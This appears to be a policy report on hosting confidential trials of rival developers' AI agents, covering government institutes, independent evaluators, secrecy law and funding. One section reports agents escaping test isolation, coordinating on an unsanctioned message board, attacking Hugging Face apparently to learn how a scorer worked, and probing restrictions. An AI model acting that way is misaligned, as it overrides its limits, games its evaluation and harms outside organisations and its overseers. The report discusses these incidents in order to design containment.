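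Separating the consortium from the testing answers most of the objections. The consortium would set the calendar, the entry rules and the message format, and an outside operator would choose the secret tasks, run the agents, hold the transcripts and rule on disputed results. The double-blind pilot divided the work between MLCommons and AVERI in a partly similar way.

The operator would need protection from the consortium that hires it. If the consortium could dismiss it halfway through a round, or demand the transcripts as its property, the members would regain control of the trials. The contract should fix the operator's term and fee for the whole round, and give the consortium's board only what each developer has agreed to disclose. Members could still choose a more agreeable operator for the next round, unless the people choosing it work for none of the entrants.

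## Could a government AI institute host the trials?

A government institute's staff don't work for any of the entrants, and the state doesn't sell AI agents. Some institutes already handle unreleased models, so a trial would extend their existing work.

### Three institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It has no statutory powers over developers, so it can test only what they agree to show it. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) states that Google DeepMind has had its most capable models tested there from the start. In December 2025 the company and the institute expanded their work to include joint research. The UK government also signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI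 in 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its agreements with developers predate that change.

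No statute establishes CAISI. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for 2026.

CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

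Singapore's institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that the government designated for the role in 2024. It too relies on voluntary access. Its clearest public work on a company's closed model is the August 2026 double-blind pilot with Google, which used a model already on sale.

None of the three appears to have published a test in which rival developers' agents worked together. In the International Network's joint exercise, each agent worked alone.

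### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI started a programme in February 2026 that comes closer to the subject. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides it into three parts: helping industry write technical standards, removing barriers to protocols that let agents work together, and research. The research covers how an agent proves its identity, so that people and other agents can deal with it securely.

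The early work consisted of consultations. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and planned sessions from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting agents. The announcement doesn't include a plan to run vendors' agents against each other.

The initiative's staff already discuss common standards with agent developers, so they could still help a host by producing the shared vocabulary that a trial lacks. The initiative's work on agent identity would need some adjustment, because an agent can't take part under a code name if it has to prove who made it.

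### How a government keeps a company's secrets

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An agency considering releasing such material normally has to warn the company and let it object.

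The words "obtained from a person" may not cover test results. B's system instructions clearly come from B, but courts have generally held that an agency doesn't "obtain" information it generates itself, unless disclosing it would reveal what the company supplied. If CAISI ran the B–C test, the score of 31 would be CAISI's own work. A transcript is harder to classify, because B's and C's agents wrote it while carrying out CAISI's tasks.

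A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, can close most of this gap. The CRADA law forbids the laboratory to disclose confidential information it obtains from the partner. It also allows the laboratory to withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. The laboratory doesn't have to withhold them, so a developer should ask for this protection in the contract. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements doesn't specify whether they are CRADAs.

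The Trade Secrets Act covers CAISI's staff, as it does the FCC's. Employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The act doesn't generally cover contractors. A company can't sue under it but can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a company could claim compensation if the government broke an explicit promise of secrecy, so a written promise is worth having.

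In the UK, section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects information that a public body obtained from someone else in confidence. Like the American exemption, it doesn't cover information the body creates itself. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, whoever created it. But officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. If a newspaper asked for the B–C score after both agents had gone on sale, the institute might find it hard to refuse.

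| Rule | What the developer hands over | Results the institute creates |
|---|---|---|
| US freedom of information, exemption 4 | Protected if confidential | Doubtful, unless they reveal what the developer supplied |
| US CRADA law | Protected if confidential | Up to five years, if the laboratory chooses |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Protected against leaks by federal employees | Protected if they contain a company's secrets |
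| UK freedom of information, section 41 | Protected, subject to a public-interest defence | Not protected |
| UK freedom of information, section 43 | Protected unless the public interest favours release | Protected unless the public interest favours release |

A security clearance is a government's permission, after a background check, for someone to see classified information. The check may screen out people who would sell secrets, but B's weights don't become classified just because a cleared official handles them.

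The UK's AI Security Institute also limits who sees what. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed, describes giving a code name to each main developer and each pre-release test. Staff work in groups with named members who see only what they need. In a trial, somebody has to see both sides of the B–C failure, so the host would need a separate list of members for each pair.

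### What CAISI and OpenMined agreed

CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in March 2026 with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the double-blind pilot. They agreed to use OpenMined's PySyft software to study ways of evaluating AI when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the findings will inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effects on workers' productivity.

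The announcement doesn't mention any AI developer, model, budget, deadline, or test involving two companies' agents. Under the CRADA law, OpenMined can protect what it gives to CAISI. But B and C aren't parties to the agreement and would gain no rights from it, so they would need their own contracts.

If all four developers signed a CRADA with CAISI for a trial, the ban on disclosing what CAISI obtained from B could stop it from passing B's messages to C's agent without B's consent. The contract would therefore need the same permitted-use clause as a private host's. CAISI could contribute staff and computers under a CRADA but couldn't pay its partners, so it couldn't reimburse a start-up for taking part.

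Even so, the OpenMined work could be very useful to a government host. If the relay between the agents ran in an enclave, the agency would hold far fewer records that anyone could request or steal.

### What Google DeepMind promised the UK

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025), Google DeepMind agrees to give the AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more information about their abilities and risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments and isn't legally binding.

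The memorandum doesn't define "priority" or promise access before release, though Google DeepMind may provide early access in practice. Its only clause on shared data concerns privacy law and personal data. It doesn't protect trade secrets or limit who in government may see a model. Separate binding contracts may do so, because the memorandum doesn't affect any such agreements. Isaac and Larter write that the partnership includes sharing "proprietary models, data and ideas", which Google would be unlikely to do without such a contract.

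The memorandum would not be enough for a trial. Google DeepMind has not agreed to let its agent talk to a rival's, and it could withdraw without breaking a contract. The relationship is useful because a host that already has working access to a developer's models has less to negotiate.

### What the state can offer

The simplest advantage of a government host is public funding, because a host that doesn't depend on the entrants' fees is freer to make decisions they dislike. A $500,000 trial would take 5% of CAISI's $10 million budget. The UK institute could afford it much more easily, because its annual budget is about eight times as large, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

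Governments also have classified knowledge of how hostile states break into computers. This would help the host test whether C's agent could trick B's into opening a power company's network, but it would add little to a test of whether two agents agree on a delivery date. B's engineers might also lack the clearance to read the transcript that explains their agent's failure. The host should keep ordinary tasks unclassified and run any classified ones separately.

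Legal powers could bring in developers who stay away, but neither the UK nor the US has given its institute any. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up voluntary access to models with advanced cyber abilities and rules out mandatory licensing under that scheme. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, but the Act's duties apply mainly to models already on the EU market.

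A US bill introduced in November would go further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Access would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The reviews would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could presumably comply without its agent being tested with a rival's, so a joint trial would need a further rule.

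### Four windows that rarely overlap

Under the June order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. This suits tests of one model, but a cross-developer trial needs several at once.

If each of the four developers releases one agent a year, on a random date, and allows a 30-day window, the chance that B's and C's windows overlap at all is about one in six. The chance that all four windows overlap at once is about one in 450. More frequent releases would improve the odds, but an overlap might still last only a day or two.

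The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier than the release version and resemble it. It says that how similar they must be is an open scientific question. Proxies are riskier in cross-play, because a small change in training could alter which signal an agent expects from its partner. A host could use proxies to find likely failures, then repeat the worst pairings with the final agents.

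The institute also writes its tests and a draft report before a model arrives. Its quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while its most thorough tests take several weeks. Preparing everything in advance would help a trial even more, because all the agents are available at once for such a short time.

### Access that depends on goodwill

All of these schemes are voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting.

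A government's testing rules can be secret too. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measurements or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Developers may well have seen it, but the public can't tell what the government checks. A host should at least publish its rules, even if it keeps the tasks and results secret.

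### When the government changes its mind

CAISI has had three names under two presidents. The Associated Press reports that CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

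More changes may follow. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the CAISI bill by early January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A developer that enters an unreleased agent in March needs to know that the same confidentiality rules will apply in September. A contract can help, because it binds the agency even if its director changes, but it can't force the agency to run next year's trial, keep its experts or resist political pressure over what to publish.

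In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. As a partial remedy, she proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. A centre could run a trial under a multi-year contract. Its staff are contractors, though, so the contract would need strict confidentiality duties in place of the Trade Secrets Act's penalties.

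### The host's other jobs

A government whose AI institute hosts a trial also buys AI, regulates it and uses it for intelligence work. Each of these roles gives officials outside the institute a reason to want the trial's records.

The UK's memorandum with Google DeepMind shows the conflict between testing and buying. It covers access to models, a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini for English schools. The parties state that taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government contracts, but the memorandum isn't binding. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations during procurement. If B's agent failed 69% of its runs with C's, officials choosing between B and C would want to know. The host should forbid the use of trial results in purchasing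 until the results are public.

Regulation is a greater worry for developers. The Congressional Research Service says the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer may fear that what it shows the host will lead to a similar order. The public may think the host exists to prompt such orders, and they have a good case if an agent is dangerous. The agreement's list of dangers that the host may report should therefore leave out ordinary cooperation failures.

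Intelligence agencies have a different interest, because they could use a security fault in B's agent against anyone who relies on it. The US government has a process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep the flaw secret for its own use. A host in the US would need a written promise that B will always hear about such faults.

One group now combines these roles. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton chairs the force that advises the president on AI. Its reported vice chairs include the chairman of the FTC, which enforces competition law, and the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. CAISI's remit includes working with intelligence agencies to evaluate AI systems. In principle, a UK or Singaporean host would face the same conflicts.

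The records would also attract thieves. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Keeping the weights with the developers would limit what thieves could steal.

### Entrants from other countries

CAISI's remit makes it an awkward host for foreign developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems for backdoors, tracking international competition and representing US interests abroad. A Chinese developer would be giving an unreleased agent to an office whose job includes looking for backdoors in such systems. European companies might worry too, because the centre also works to ensure American dominance of international standards.

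American developers would probably feel the same about a Chinese government host. More entrants might accept the UK or Singapore, but both work closely with the US. Any government host is likely to attract mainly developers from its own and friendly countries, so some agent pairings that customers will encounter would go untested.

### A host shared by several countries

A shared host could reassure developers that no single government controls the results. The International Network's institutes have divided the work of one joint exercise, but that exercise didn't test unreleased agents, so it provides little evidence that the Network could protect a developer's secrets.

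The UK and US institutes have come closer to hosting such trials. In late 2024 they published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, after both models had gone on sale. Two governments can evidently coordinate tests of the same unreleased model, but each of these tests involved only one developer's model.

Different secrecy laws become a problem when several governments hold the same file. Suppose institutes in the UK, the US and Singapore each keep the B–C transcript. Singapore has no general freedom-of-information law, and the US exemption doesn't weigh the public interest, but the UK's section 43 exemption does. A journalist would apply in the country with the weakest protection, and publication there would end the secrecy everywhere. The simplest solution is for one institute to hold the transcripts under one country's law.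 The others could help write the tasks, check the relay's attestation and receive only the agreed scores.

Governments could also create an international organisation with its own legal status. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has archives that national authorities can't search, and its statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets. But that statute took effect in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency, and an AI developer may release several generations of agents in that time. A first trial would therefore have to rely on one institute's contract with the developers, with other countries' institutes overseeing the method.

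## Could an independent laboratory host the trials and keep the agents contained?

A handful of organisations outside government also test unreleased AI models. Several already work with rival developers, so they wouldn't have to build those relationships from scratch. But they have few staff, and in 2026 agents under test reached real outside computers more than once.

### The candidates

METR measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR carried out with developers, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC (2026).

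Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. It has compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints, which are versions saved during training (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). It also sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks unwanted actions (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). A trial would show Apollo how unreleased agents misbehave before other security companies could find out, so its contract would have to keep trial data away from the product team.

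Transluce examines how developers test their own models. AVERI has rare practical experience with enclaves from Google's double-blind pilot. Irregular, a security-testing company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI. The commercial firm Vals AI builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks. Of all this work, that is perhaps the closest to one agent buying from another. CNBC reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

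None of these organisations appears to have published a test in which rivals' agents worked together.

### The access terms of late 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic said it was setting up three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, and those in the highest also get access close to an employee's. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

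On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. The table compares those agreements, as described by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz, with METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
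| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff do | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitoring is planned | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | One training run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, plus training data and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months |
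| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Those tests | One part of OpenAI's testing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can restrict what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

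In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that OpenAI had linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

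The critics are right about the pledge, since no employee works under limits like these. But a trial host needs only a connection to each agent, some logs when a pair fails, and an engineer who can explain them. Deep access could even be a disadvantage for a host, because an evaluator that had spent months inside B would know far more about B's agent than about C's, and C might doubt its rulings.

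### One laboratory, several rivals' secrets

In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of testing Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. METR's list of updates shows that another three-week exercise began at OpenAI in July. By mid-November METR had agreements with both companies. An evaluator who has found a weakness at one developer will naturally look for it at the next, which makes the evaluator better at the job but also passes knowledge between competitors.

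Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Remedies under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. During a July pilot review at OpenAI, the company escorted the outside researchers and lent them devices that never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

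METR has already held several rivals' secrets for one project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says the participants were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what could go into the public one. This appears to be the closest public precedent for the host's role, although METR doesn't appear to have connected the models to each other.

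The project's schedule is also worth copying. METR assessed whatever each company had at the time and planned to repeat the exercise periodically, independently of product launches. A fixed date lets four developers each enter their best internal agent, even though their launch windows almost never overlap.

*How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR keeps confidential projects apart. Each unreleased model gets an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output, and they work on a separate copy of the analysis software. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that saying "we don't have access to that model" can give away which models it does have.

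In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research promises to share confidential information with as few people as is practical and to keep anyone with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

Safeguards designed for one model at a time don't quite fit cross-play. A transcript of agents B and C contains both agents' messages, so under METR's rule only someone cleared for both models could read it. The host could give each developer two dedicated staff to handle its harness and logs. Three scorers would read messages from every pairing but never see a harness or private reasoning. The ban on working for two developers at once would then apply to the dedicated staff but not to the scorers. The scorers should not be embedded at any entrant, which would rule out METR's six researchers at Anthropic. An observer from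 C who watched the scorers would read B's messages, so each developer could safely watch only its own agent's set-up.

Separate teams don't protect against a break-in. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR API key, a password that lets software use a model. They used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The key gave access only to public models, and METR (2026) believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A stolen key to an unreleased agent would be far worse. In a trial, every key should work only during scheduled runs and stop working after the expected number of messages, so a thief could do little with it.

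Outside audits offer some reassurance, but how much depends on the type of audit. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* contains an independent auditor's examination of the platform on which METR runs evaluations. SOC 2 is an American auditing standard for service companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. A developer handing over an unreleased agent should ask for a Type 2 report. Apollo was still working towards Type 2 certification in November 2025.

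### Agents that reached the outside world

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were being tested without their cyber safeguards, and that a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. ITPro identified Irregular as the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A supplier that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake with all of them, and a laboratory hosting their trials could do the same.

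A government host could have similar problems. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, again without its cyber safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. This time the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

The largest case came from OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked.

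One of OpenAI's models also kept probing its surroundings after it ran into restrictions, where earlier systems had tended to stop, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI halted access to the model, added new tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored restricted access. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but no court has ruled on that claim.

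METR's record looks better so far. An initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders, and METR promised a more detailed account.

### Containing agents that have to talk

When agents are tested in isolation, any message between two of them is a warning sign. In these trials, the two agents in a run must exchange messages, so the host has to distinguish permitted messages from the rest. With 25 simultaneous runs, 50 agent copies are active and form 1,225 possible pairs, only 25 of which should be able to communicate. Each run therefore needs its own closed network, with the relay as the only path between its two agents.

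Wiping the agents' memory between runs limits leaks and also protects the results. If B's agent in one run could leave a note for its copy in the next, the second copy might already know what C's agent means by "deadline", and the pair's score would rise without either developer fixing anything. But wiping memory also makes the trials less realistic, because an agent that normally remembers its suppliers for months will behave differently without that memory. Anthropic acknowledges a similar tradeoff in running code for its chatbot, Claude, in temporary, isolated workspaces, which limit what Claude can do as well as the harm it can cause.

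The misconfigured tests showed that a plan for isolation is not enough. Before each round and after every change, the host should have people who didn't build the environments check from inside each one that nothing outside can be reached. If the agents stay on their developers' servers, the host can isolate only its relay, so each developer would have to let an outsider make the same check on its servers.

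Two choices would make the trial safer than the tests that went wrong. First, because the trial is about purchases and delivery dates, it should use agents as customers will receive them, with every safeguard on. The models in the incidents Anthropic described were running without their cyber safeguards. Second, the trial can run without the live internet. The host can give its imitation shops and inboxes web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so that if isolation failed, a request would normally reach nobody.

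The scoring software needs separate protection, given METR's conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. It should run on a machine that the agents can't contact, and it should receive only the final record of each run, such as the agreed price and date.

### Stopping the trial and telling people

The host must be able to stop any run without the agents' cooperation. Any member of its staff should be able to do this without asking permission, and each developer should be able to withdraw its own agent immediately. If a run takes 15 minutes, a false alarm wastes little time. Before each round, the host should rehearse stopping a run with dummy agents and time how long it takes for all messages to stop and every agent to shut down.

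The enclaves and the relay leave few records, so a quick shutdown could destroy the evidence. The host should therefore cut the connections first, then save an encrypted log, and only then shut down the machines. The developers would have to agree beforehand on who may open that log, and that nobody opens it unless there is an incident. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that joined the Hugging Face investigation, planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Reuters reports that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit.

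Discovering an escape can take longer than stopping it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The host should therefore review its network records every day of the trial, and the deadlines suggested below should run from the first evidence of an escape, even if the full cause is not yet known.

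| Who must hear | How soon | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The developers of both agents in the run | At once, by phone | Which agent did what, with the messages leading up to it |
| The outside organisation that an agent reached | As soon as the host can identify it, and within 24 hours | The times, the systems affected and anything the agent may have changed |
| The authority named in the contract | Within 24 hours | The same facts, and the developers' names |
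| The other entrants | The same day | That the round has stopped, and whether the incident exposed their secrets |

Both developers need the call because C's agent may have persuaded B's agent to take the action. The outside organisation can receive what it needs to secure its systems without learning about an unreleased product, at least at first. If it needs to know more, its safety should come before the developers' secrecy, and the contract should settle that in advance. A developer might have 48 hours to answer a finding about a dangerous ability, but that would be far too long once an agent has entered someone's computer.

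### Is a laboratory this size big enough?

After Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. A trial is a much smaller job than an audit because the host decides in advance how many tasks and runs there will be.

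By the earlier guesses, all 2,000 runs would take about 20 hours, so computing time isn't the obstacle. The host could spread the runs over three working days and switch everything off at night, without hiring a night shift to watch the agents.

Reading the transcripts takes longer. The invented scores imply 346 failed runs. If each contains 40 messages of about 375 words, one person would need about an hour to read each run and nearly nine weeks to read them all. Reading a sample of ten failures from each of the ten pairings would take 100 hours, or 200 if two people read each transcript. Three scorers could finish the double reading in under two weeks.

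The team might number 15: eight staff dedicated to the four developers, three scorers, two people for the relay and isolation, one incident handler and one manager. That would be about a third of METR's staff or half of Vals AI's. METR could probably manage one round, particularly as it has already collected secrets from four developers for one report. But it would have to postpone other work and exclude anyone embedded at a participating developer. Running a round every few months would need a permanent team, which none of these laboratories seems able to spare.

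They also have weaknesses that money alone won't quickly fix. Their expertise lies mostly in dangerous abilities, deception and security, so they would need help from people who know purchasing or insurance to write realistic tasks for two agents. Their access depends on developers who can decline to renew it. A for-profit host could also be sold between rounds. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, though Goodfire reportedly turned it down. If one of the four developers bought the host, it would also acquire any information the host still held about the other three. The contract should require the host to delete its records before any such sale and let the other developers withdraw.

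A laboratory that knows the developers, such as METR, could run and score the agents, while a separate security firm tested the isolation and had the power to stop the trial. The security firm wouldn't need to see any transcripts, so it could provide an independent check without learning the developers' secrets.

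## Who should pay the host, and does vendor payment compromise it?

A host with 15 staff needs a reliable income, and the developers who enter the trial are the obvious source. Phone and router makers already pay for their own tests. This arrangement, known as vendor-pays, has long been used, and researchers have measured its effects in other industries.

### How vendor-pays works

A phone maker chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its phone, and pays the certification body that approves it. The FCC pays neither. Product-safety testing works in much the same way. An American toy maker, for example, pays a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts.

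When the vendor pays, the company that profits from a product bears the cost of testing it, and the number of laboratories can grow with the number of products. Vendor payment also saves officials' time. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), the agency decided in 1998 to let private certification bodies approve devices, a job its own staff had done, so that it could move people from paperwork to enforcement.

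The weakness is that a strict laboratory may lose customers. Suppose laboratory X fails one phone in ten, and laboratory Y would fail only one in fifty of the same phones. A manufacturer with a launch deadline will prefer Y, even if X is more accurate. Y's engineers could get their lower failure rate without lying, for example by repeating a borderline test until the phone passes. Manufacturers have plenty of choice, since the FCC recognises 39 certification bodies and many more laboratories. In 2026 the FCC accepted that commercial relationships may deter people in the industry from reporting bad practice, and ordered its staff to set up a confidential channel for reporting it.

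### The checks on a paid laboratory

The main check is accreditation. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, bars laboratories from letting commercial, financial or other pressures compromise their impartiality. They must continually look for risks to their impartiality and be able to show how they remove or reduce each one. The clause still allows customers to choose and pay the laboratory. Laboratories generally pay their accreditation bodies, so those bodies can face the same pressure.

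The FCC also relies on re-testing after products go on sale. Each certification body must test samples of the product types it has approved, and the industry has been unsure whether the quota is 5% of each year's approvals. But the certification body is examining its own decisions, and it may ask the manufacturer for the sample, so the manufacturer can send a good one. In 2026 the FCC told its staff to revise the procedures and publish significant failures. It declined for now to adopt a proposal to stop certification bodies from reviewing tests by laboratories under the same ownership.

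Until 2025 the FCC didn't bar laboratories because of who owned them. Its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) now excludes any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body in which a "prohibited entity" holds 10% or more of the shares or votes, or which such an entity otherwise controls. Prohibited entities include foreign adversary governments and companies on several US national security lists. Laboratories must also report every stake of 5% or more, whoever holds it, and they lose their recognition if they report falsely. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled ‘Bad Labs’*, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said "trusting a lab like Huawei" to keep out banned equipment was not "a smart bet".

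The ownership rule protects national security but doesn't address ordinary commercial pressure. A manufacturer that isn't on any of the lists can still own a laboratory, and any manufacturer can still choose and pay one. But the thresholds would suit a host, which could bar entrants and their large investors from holding a stake of 10% or more in it, and could publish all stakes above 5%.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on the plants

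Nobody appears to have measured how often paying the laboratory distorts a radio test. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the state's pollution regulator and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The safeguards were much like those in radio testing. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed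 false reports could lose its certificate.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system had four parts:

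- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
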